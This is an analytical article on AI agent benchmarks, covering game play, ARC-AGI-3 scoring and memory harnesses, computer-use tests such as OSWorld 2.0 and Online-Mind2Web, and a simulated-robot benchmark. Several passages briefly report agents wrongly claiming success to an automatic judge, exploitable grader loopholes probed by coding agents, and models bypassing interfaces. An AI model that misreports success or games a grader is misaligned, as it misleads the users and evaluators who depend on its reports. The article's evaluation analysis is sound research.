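Lumine 2 trained on over 10,000 hours of gameplay across 134 games, apparently including the main part of Cyberpunk. The run therefore doesn't show that a general model could play the game from the screen without such training. Lumine 2 also finished Phantom Liberty, an expansion with a new story that wasn't in its training data. This is the best evidence that it learned more than particular routes, but it's a fairly mild test because the expansion has the same controls and visual style as the main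 game. Lumine 2 also made hours of progress in unrelated games that it hadn't trained on, such as Honkai: Star Rail, though this is a much weaker result than finishing them.

### A memory of seconds and a memory of minutes

A model that receives five frames a second soon has far more history than it can process in the 0.2 seconds between frames. The first version, *Lumine* (2025), kept the last 20 frames as short-term memory and its own earlier reasoning as long-term memory. It still had delays, even running on several graphics cards.

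Lumine 2 keeps two histories. The first covers the last 24 seconds, or about 120 frames, which is enough to judge how an enemy is moving or whether a jump succeeded. The second goes back several minutes and, according to Faisal, holds earlier steps of the model's reasoning. It might record that a door was locked and that the plan was to try the roof. This information can then influence the model's choices long after the frames showing the door have dropped out of the first history.

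Both histories have to stay within a fixed limit throughout the game. Tan and colleagues call the method Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid. A sliding history drops its oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. A sawtooth history grows for a while and is then cut back, so a graph of its length looks like saw teeth. Cutting back only occasionally can save computation, because a language model can usually reuse earlier calculations as long as the beginning of its input stays the same.

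Even if the longer history covered ten minutes, that would be just 0.7% of the Cyberpunk run. Lumine 2 could finish anyway, probably because the game saves the player's progress, displays the current objective and marks the way to it. This breaks a 24-hour story into a long series of shorter tasks, and the model can start most of them from what is on the screen. So the length of the run is stronger evidence of steady control than of long memory.

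This fits the failure analysis by Tan and colleagues, who found that low-level control, such as aiming and moving, is no longer the main limit. Recurring failures pointed to weak memory for what the agent had seen and weak in-context learning, which means learning from events in the current session without further training. An agent with weak in-context learning might keep losing to the same opponent in the same way, however well it aims.

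A longer history may not fix this, since several models did worse on *VisGym* when given their full history. The Minecraft agents relied on written notes instead. After repeated defeats, they wrote down rules for fighting the dragon, such as approaching only when it had landed, and all four agents could read them later. One agent's warning about a fault in Mineflayer led to a helper function that appears in 655 of the team's programs. But Mineflayer had already turned the world into names and coordinates, which are easy to write down. An agent that plays from the screen would first have to describe a place or a movement in words, or store the images.

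## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with two kinds of memory

The Minecraft agents relied on written notes to remember what they had learned. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, published results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored at most 62.7% with only its notes, and up to 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from move to move. The foundation also runs two static tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

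### A puzzle with examples and a game without instructions

A static ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids. The model has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this simple example, each number stands for a colour:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     0 0 5     0 0 0     ? ? ?
0 2 0  →  0 2 0     0 0 5  →  0 0 5     0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
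0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     0 0 5     7 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The rule is to extend the coloured cell until it fills its column, so the answer has 7s down the left side. Real puzzles have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper for the newer test, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which takes more steps of reasoning.

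An ARC-AGI-3 game comes with no examples or instructions. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In the game cd82, for instance, one key rotates a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. The player has to discover what the keys do and what the aim is by acting. ARC Prize tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

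The games wait for each action, so the player's speed doesn't matter. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already met.

### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. Thinking is free. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, its efficiency is $r_l = h_l/a_l$. The level score is the square of that ratio, up to a cap of 115%:

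$$S_l = \min(r_l^2,\ 1.15)$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the model completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth, and fails the sixth. It completes 83% of the levels, but its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/21, or 54%.

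To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. The technical paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because completing a level that slowly would earn at most 4% anyway. But players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to score on later levels.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 participants, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, and nobody played the same game twice. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

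ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning at least two people finished each one. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline excludes anyone who failed the level, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The gap in July 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By July, the scores had risen, but they were still far below the same models' static scores. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these figures in percent:

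| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |

OpenAI also reports 7.8% for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The gap is smaller than the scores suggest, because the static score is the share of puzzles solved, while the interactive score also penalises extra actions. A model that finished every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%. Familiarity with ARC puzzles may also have raised the static scores. The technical paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many ARC puzzles.

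Even so, models were failing the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket and had detected the paint by its sixth, but it never used these observations together to copy the pattern. Both models also misidentified games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout.

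Even completing a level could reinforce a model's mistaken idea of how a game works. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions by acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this error, but Opus kept acting on the same assumption in the second level and never recovered.

### What the model forgets between moves

Each move in ARC-AGI-3 is a separate request to the model. The model can use information from earlier requests only if the harness sends it again or the provider has stored it. This matters especially for models that produce private reasoning before they reply, because a harness may keep only the reply.

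OpenAI investigated Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded this private reasoning after every action. Suppose Sol works out what the rotation key does in cd82 but replies only with its next move. On the next turn, it can see its past moves and any notes in its replies, but not its conclusion about the key, so it may have to work out the rule again.

The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 frames, and a game can easily last longer than that.

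OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about one-sixth of the previous amount. *VisGym* found that models often did worse with their full history than with the last few turns, but compaction shortens the history and is meant to keep what the model has learned.

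Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% comes from the secret games that ARC Prize uses for official results, so OpenAI's result on the public games does not show that Sol was better. With the original harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the secret ones. The technical paper describes the public games as easier, though ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

### GPT-6 Astra with each harness

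ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, that means keeping the hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for the secret games at each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

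| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

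At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Its score with the Provider Adapter was at least 96.7% at every effort setting, so it didn't need much reasoning per move as long as it could keep what it had already worked out. It needed much more reasoning with the Standard harness and still scored lower. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

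Strangely, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness. Without private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. But each score comes from a single run, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of hidden reasoning from that of compaction, since both changed together. Something besides memory also improved between July and September, since Astra scored 62.7% with only its notes, compared with Sol's 7.8% in the official harness of July. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but only Astra had the better memory settings.

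By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize. Some smaller models still had a gap like Sol's. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the static tests and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists one score per model without naming the harness, so poor memory settings may explain some of the low scores.

### Shorthand notes and fewer moves than people

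Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. In another, it recorded the turn, its exact position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise. Even so, the Standard scores suggest that the notes left out a lot that Astra needed.

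With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

The score hardly rewards this efficiency. A level reaches the 115% cap when the model uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so halving the actions doesn't raise the score further. Future models can't improve much on 99.9%, so ARC Prize would have to compare action counts directly to tell them apart.

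Astra also cost far more than a person. Its best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 secret games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Should the harness count?

The technical paper argued against special harnesses because ARC Prize didn't want to measure how much human thought had gone into them. One example was a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three public games. In a variant of another game, tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness, so the harness's success didn't carry over to every new game.

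Astra's memory settings contain no advice about puzzle games. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, and argues that a test should match the way people use a model. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, accepts general settings available to every customer. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

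ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and leaves the model to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

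The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next without having to write anything down. Under the Standard harness, the model can't see its earlier reasoning, so besides playing the game it has to write explanations for itself to use on later moves. Writing such explanations is a useful skill, but the human baseline doesn't measure it.

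A third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, went well beyond memory by letting Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

### Grids of numbers instead of pictures

None of these official scores measures vision. According to ARC Prize's documentation, each frame is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and OpenAI confirms that the model receives it as text. Human testers saw coloured squares on a screen. The models also receive the static puzzles as numbers, and a model that can't accept images can still take all three tests. Astra's 99.9% therefore isn't evidence that it could play from the screen. The gap of July 2026 also appeared without any images, so poor visual perception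 can't explain it.

Reading a layout from 4,096 numbers may itself be difficult, though. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when given numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given a picture. Banwait ran only one trial per format, but the result agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding that pictures worked better than text grids on this benchmark.

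The technical paper argues, by contrast, that neither perception nor the input format was limiting frontier models, citing the jump to 97.1% in the Duke harness. But that harness let the model analyse its history with Python code, so the model may have found the objects by calculation instead of reading them from the grid. Astra's results are better evidence that a strong enough model can manage with text alone.

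ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it points out that the games are much simpler than the real world. They have fixed goals, nothing changes between the model's actions, and they are deterministic, which means that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Once Astra has worked out what a key does, it can rely on that for the rest of the game, whereas a robot's grip that held one cup may fail on the next.

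## Computer use: finding a button and finishing a task

Office software is less predictable than an ARC-AGI-3 game. A page can load slowly, a pop-up can cover a button, and an email that arrives halfway through can change the task. Researchers mainly test models on such software by asking them to find a button in one screenshot, predict the next action in a recorded session, or complete a task on a working computer. The best models now find over 90% of buttons but leave more than half of the longer tasks unfinished.

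### One expense claim, three tests

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. In one, a typical piece of office work, the user asks the model to submit a reimbursement claim in a portal called ExpenseFlow. The model has to read a guide to the account codes, find receipts in the user's email, match them to bank charges and copy personal details from an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the model is working, and the model has to ask the user about an inconsistency.

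A test like *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) would need only one screenshot of the portal. The benchmark measures grounding in programming, creative, engineering, scientific and office software, on high-resolution screens full of small controls. Each item has a screenshot, an instruction such as "attach a receipt", and a box marking the right control. The model sees only the screenshot and the instruction, and gives a point, which is correct if it falls inside the box. As with the clicking tasks in ROSE, nothing happens after the click, and the model doesn't need to know which receipt to attach.

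Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded sessions on real websites, would use a recording of a person filing the claim. At each step, the model gets the recorded page and predicts which element the person used and what they did with it. Its scores are the share of steps that match the recording and the share of tasks in which every step matches.

OSWorld gives the model a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task in the first version of OSWorld as an instruction, a saved starting state, and a script that inspects the final state. The model gets screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard actions. OSWorld 2.0 checks about 27 requirements per task, called checkpoints, and gives partial credit for those the model meets.

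Suppose a model files the claim but enters the wrong daily allowance and forgets an attachment. Claude Opus 4.7 made mistakes of this kind on the real task. With invented but plausible numbers of steps and checkpoints, the scores would be:

| Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Clicks on the right button | 100% |
| Mind2Web, steps | Matches 38 of 40 recorded actions | 95% |
| Mind2Web, whole task | Two actions don't match | 0% |
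| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Meets 25 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints | 93% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full success | Misses two checkpoints | 0% |

An accounts department would probably send the claim back, so the last row should matter more to the user than the 93%.

### Better clicking and a smaller gain in task completion

In September 2026, OpenAI published scores on both ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

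| | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 72.6% |
| Gain in points | 15.8 | 6.9 |

The gains on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld 2.0 are on different scales. One point on ScreenSpot-Pro means one more correct click per hundred separate questions. On OSWorld 2.0, it means the average credit per task rises by one percentage point, and a single checkpoint may depend on dozens of clicks or on none. The OSWorld figures cover only the offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access.

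The remaining errors give a slightly better comparison. Sol missed 23.1% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and Astra missed 7.3%, about two-thirds fewer. On OSWorld 2.0, Sol lost 34.3% of the credit and Astra lost 27.4%, only a fifth less. If bad clicks had caused most of Sol's losses, Astra should have recovered more of that credit, so most of the lost credit probably has other causes.

This is weak evidence, because a model in a live task can miss a button, see that nothing happened and click again. It may also avoid the screen altogether. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to the software. The figures also don't show how much of the 6.9 points came from better clicking, since Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. Measuring that would require improving one model's clicking while leaving the rest of it unchanged.

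Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 122 to be genuine failures. Choosing the wrong place or control caused only 9 of these. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action without detecting that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Another 43 were planning failures, such as ignoring part of the instruction. The two AI models that first labelled the runs agreed only moderately about causes, so the exact numbers are rough, but bad clicks were much less common than either of the other two problems.

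Models fail the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 for similar reasons. They forget requirements, miss messages that arrive during the work, and guess when they should ask the user. They spend less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Latency also makes some clicks miss. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so the model clicks where the close button used to be. ScreenSpot-Pro would have counted the same click as correct. Such delays help explain why a task that is easy for a person may be hard for a model. Of the tasks people were expected to finish within half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the models, as measured by the models' average partial credit.

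### How many tasks the models finish

OpenAI did not publish Astra's full-success rate, the share of tasks in which it met every checkpoint. Other developers and testers report both measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for three Claude models, obtained after corrections to the tasks and grading. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. All figures are percentages.

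| Model | Partial credit | Full success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 18.2 | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7 | 27.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7 | 44.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 39.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Anthropic |

If Fable 5.1 had met each checkpoint independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would have fully completed about 0.1% of tasks with 27 checkpoints. Its actual full-success rate is far higher because its misses are concentrated in some of the tasks. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned an average of 62% of the credit.

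Partial credit doesn't reliably predict how many tasks a system finishes. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Three other systems with partial scores of about 73% finished between 28% and 36% of the tasks, so Astra's rate may be near that range, although Astra's score comes only from the offline subset.

By late November, newer models had not clearly improved on these scores. Steel's table of published results lists partial credit on the offline subset as 70.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon (Gemini's best of three runs). As of 5 December 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

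There seems to be no human success rate for OSWorld 2.0. Two people completed each task while the developers were checking it, and skilled users need a median of about 1.6 hours. This suggests that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't show how often a person would meet all 27 checkpoints on the first attempt.

Tasks in the original OSWorld (2024) take people about two minutes, and gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives a human score of 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best system. The models, however, took a corrected version, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced. According to gentic.news, the update fixed more than 300 faults, so some people may have failed because a task was broken. Even so, models now do very well on short computer tasks, while the best finish fewer than half of the long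 ones.

### How recorded sessions mislead

As with recorded driving data, a score based on recorded sessions can be too low or too high. Suppose the person in the recording opened the earlier expense report from a menu. A model that finds the same report with the search box gets no credit for that step, although its method works just as well. If it chooses equally good alternatives at 4 of 40 steps, its step score is 90% and it is marked as failing the whole task, even though it would have succeeded on a live system.

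If the model opens the wrong person's report at step 5, it loses credit for that step, and the recording continues with the correct report. The model scores 97.5% if it gets every other step right. On a live system, it might have copied the wrong person's details into the claim, or noticed the mistake and gone back, but the recording can't test for either.

Recordings also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks against the current websites. For 47% of them, the task no longer worked or the recorded route was outdated.

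### The same kind of task on live websites

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test agents on live websites. Its 300 tasks, some taken from Mind2Web and some new, cover 136 sites. Each agent started on the relevant site and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every attempt.

OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. These scores looked poor because developers had recently reported success rates close to 90%. Those rates came from WebVoyager, which also uses live websites, so the comparison does not show a difference between offline and online testing. Xue and colleagues gave no offline scores for the six agents.

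They found other reasons for the gap. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and its tasks are often easy. An agent that typed one Google query and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark tasks as successful when agents wrongly reported success.

Most of Operator's errors (57.7%) were wrong or missing filters and sorting options, rather than failures to find buttons. For example, an agent may find the price filter but set the wrong range.

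People can't check every new agent by hand, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. It uses a language model to list the task's requirements, pick out the relevant screenshots, and judge whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of attempts, and the agent success rates it produced differed from the human-judged rates by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

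WebJudge matches human judgments more closely on overall success rates than on individual verdicts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The published percentages imply that it rejected about 29 of Operator's successful attempts and accepted about 20 of its failed ones. About one verdict in six was therefore wrong, yet the resulting success rate of 58.3% was only three points below the human figure. On SeeAct's attempts, WebJudge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, but a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed 69.3% of the time. WebJudge is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether a particular task succeeded.

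### Broken websites and unreliable graders

A live website can also fail during a test. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 5 of the 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, a test on the open web, involved broken tasks. Some agents ran into a dead search engine or a check designed to block bots. Even the original OSWorld, which runs mostly on its own virtual machines, has eight Google Drive tasks that may not start properly. Testers can leave them out and run 361 tasks instead of 369, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page.

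OSWorld 2.0 avoids much of this by using its own copies of 31 websites, including the bank and the expense portal. The copies start in the same state every time, and the grader can inspect them directly. But developers may, over time, train agents that exploit the copies' quirks.

Graders can also fail an agent wrongly. Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The agent had completed the task in 16 of those cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. For the first OSWorld, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong. One of its tasks was about a battery that the virtual machine didn't have.

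Such faults matter most for strong models. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for just under 4% of the failures of a model that scores 20%, but 30% of the failures of a model that scores 90%.

The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often graders pass bad work. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the route, a driving route can pass. The developers looked for such loopholes by reviewing runs and having coding agents attack the graders. They also found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for instance by reading data directly from the browser. Whether that is fair depends on whether the test is meant to measure the result or the use of the software.

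Corrections to a benchmark can change scores by almost as much as a new model does. Steel lists an earlier partial score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic measured 75.4% for the same model after the benchmark's August update and further corrections. This 4.8-point rise compares with a 6.9-point difference between Sol and Astra, so scores from different benchmark releases are weak evidence of small differences between models.

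Partial credit doesn't always produce higher scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and uses AI judges to check agents' progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which gives credit only for the final result. One possible reason is that an agent can reach the right result without completing every subgoal. The subgoal checks also found click errors among the failures, so better grounding should still help.

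### Cost, time and the step limit

Locating a button takes one answer, but a task in OSWorld 2.0 can take hundreds of actions, which makes testing expensive. The average task cost about $25 with GPT-5.5 and about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark with Opus. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested several agents on live websites with Online-Mind2Web. The best, SeeAct with GPT-5, scored 42.3% for $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.3% for $1,610.

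High costs discourage repeated runs, and 108 tasks is a small sample. For a model that finishes 40% of them in a single pass, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Anthropic averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of luck within each task but doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks.

In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, so Astra earned more credit in roughly half the time. The partial score doesn't account for time, though a user waiting for an expense claim would notice the difference.

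The step limit can change how two models compare. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 earns 46.7% partial credit and Opus 4.7 earns 20.3% when the limit is 150 steps. With 500 steps, they are almost level, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 can send several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 sent only one in these runs, so the scores under the shorter limit partly reflect how the harness counts steps.

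## WorldLeague: correct answers and unmet goals in the same robot episode

The computer-use models were tested separately on perception and action, so we can't tell from their scores whether a failed task began with a misread screen. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tests both abilities in the same episode. In its benchmark, WorldLeague, a model directs a simulated robot and then answers questions about the episode.

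Models answered every question correctly in 347 episodes, and in 249 of those (71.8%) they earned no credit for the physical task. But they also earned none in 76.3% of all episodes, so much of the 71.8% reflects how hard the tasks are.

### Sixty goals in simulated rooms

Zhou and colleagues sort the 60 tasks into six dimensions by their main difficulty:

| Dimension | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
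| Navigation | 5 | Visit six rooms in a set order and collect items on a tray |
| Goal grounding | 17 | Find a hidden object by deciding where to look and what to move |
| Geometric reconfiguration | 17 | Turn a cutting board so that it fits into a narrow slot |
| Physical reasoning | 7 | Stack a board and two boxes so that the tower stands |
| Temporal memory | 8 | Work out which object has changed since an earlier look, and deliver it |
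| Constraint management | 6 | Clear a work area, deliver an apple, and clear the area again if the obstruction returns |

Eight multimodal language models control the robot through a harness called WorldHarness. At each step, the model gets the goal, camera pictures and feedback on its last movement. It replies with a command such as "raise the arm by 8 cm", "move the base 40 cm to the right" or "release". A controller works out the joint movements, carries them out, and reports whether the movement finished or why it stopped. The model therefore decides where to grasp, how far to move and when to let go, rather than giving a higher-level command like "put the cup in drawer 2". The number of decisions allowed ranges from 10 to 342, depending on the task.

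The other five systems are three VLAs and two world-action models, which predict future camera images together with the robot's actions. All five send motor commands directly, on the types of robot they were trained on. They attempt only 59 of the tasks, because the goal of task T52 is already met at the start.

### Partial credit, full success and a late request

Each task has $m$ requirements, and the evaluator gives each one a credit $p_j$ between 0 and 1, based on a record of the robot's movements and the state of the scene. The Interactive Score is the average credit on a scale of 100:

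$$I = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

Physical success is stricter. It equals 1 only if the robot meets every requirement $G_j$ and breaks none of the task's constraints $C$, and otherwise it is 0:

$$S = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[G_j]\ \prod_{C} \mathbf{1}[C]$$

In task T38, the robot inspects nine food items before the model learns which of them to deliver. The task has four requirements: finish the inspection, reach the late request, select the right items and deliver them all. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra met only the first two, so each got $I = 50$ and $S = 0$. Claude Fable 5.2 met all four. The other five language models never finished the inspection.

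The partial score shows that Sol and Astra stopped making progress once they had to act on what they had seen. It doesn't show whether they failed to recall the items or couldn't pick them up.

A model can also fail a task by breaking a constraint, even if it meets every requirement. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on a task that involved comparing the contents of boxes at two different times, so it got $I = 100$ and $S = 0$.

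### Seventy-three questions after the robot stops

When an episode ends, Zhou and colleagues finalize the physical result and then ask the model about the scene. The 60 tasks include 73 questions: 32 about the initial scene, 27 about the final state, and 14 about what happened in between. The model answers from an opening overview, the final pictures and its saved notes. It knows the questions in advance because they appear in the task instructions.

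There are only 13 more questions than tasks, so at least 47 tasks have a single question. For most tasks, "every answer correct" therefore means answering one question correctly, while physical success may take dozens of correct decisions.

### Thirteen goals out of sixty

The table gives the results of the main run, which had one episode per system and task. The question scores are percentages averaged over tasks.

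| System | Interactive Score | Goals met | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 28.58 | 13 of 60 | 73.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.28 | 9 of 60 | 84.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.06 | 8 of 60 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.86 | 5 of 60 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 9.08 | 2 of 60 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.31 | 2 of 60 | 71.3 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 5.47 | 1 of 60 | 63.3 |
| Jev-1.14.0 | 4.64 | 1 of 60 | 73.2 |
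| GR00T-N1.5 (VLA) | 8.79 | 3 of 59 | – |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 8.11 | 3 of 59 | – |
| Xiaomi XR-1 (VLA) | 2.82 | 0 of 59 | – |
| Awomo-0.5I (world-action) | 6.75 | 2 of 59 | – |
| OpenWAM-Alpha (world-action) | 3.81 | 0 of 59 | – |

All eight language models met the goal of T52, where they only had to leave an object in its container. On the other tasks, Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev met no goals, and GR00T scored higher than Kimi (8.79 to 7.54).

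Fable met the most goals in four of the six dimensions. Sol and Astra met three of the six constraint-management goals, while Fable met one. The only success in physical reasoning was a tower that Sol built.

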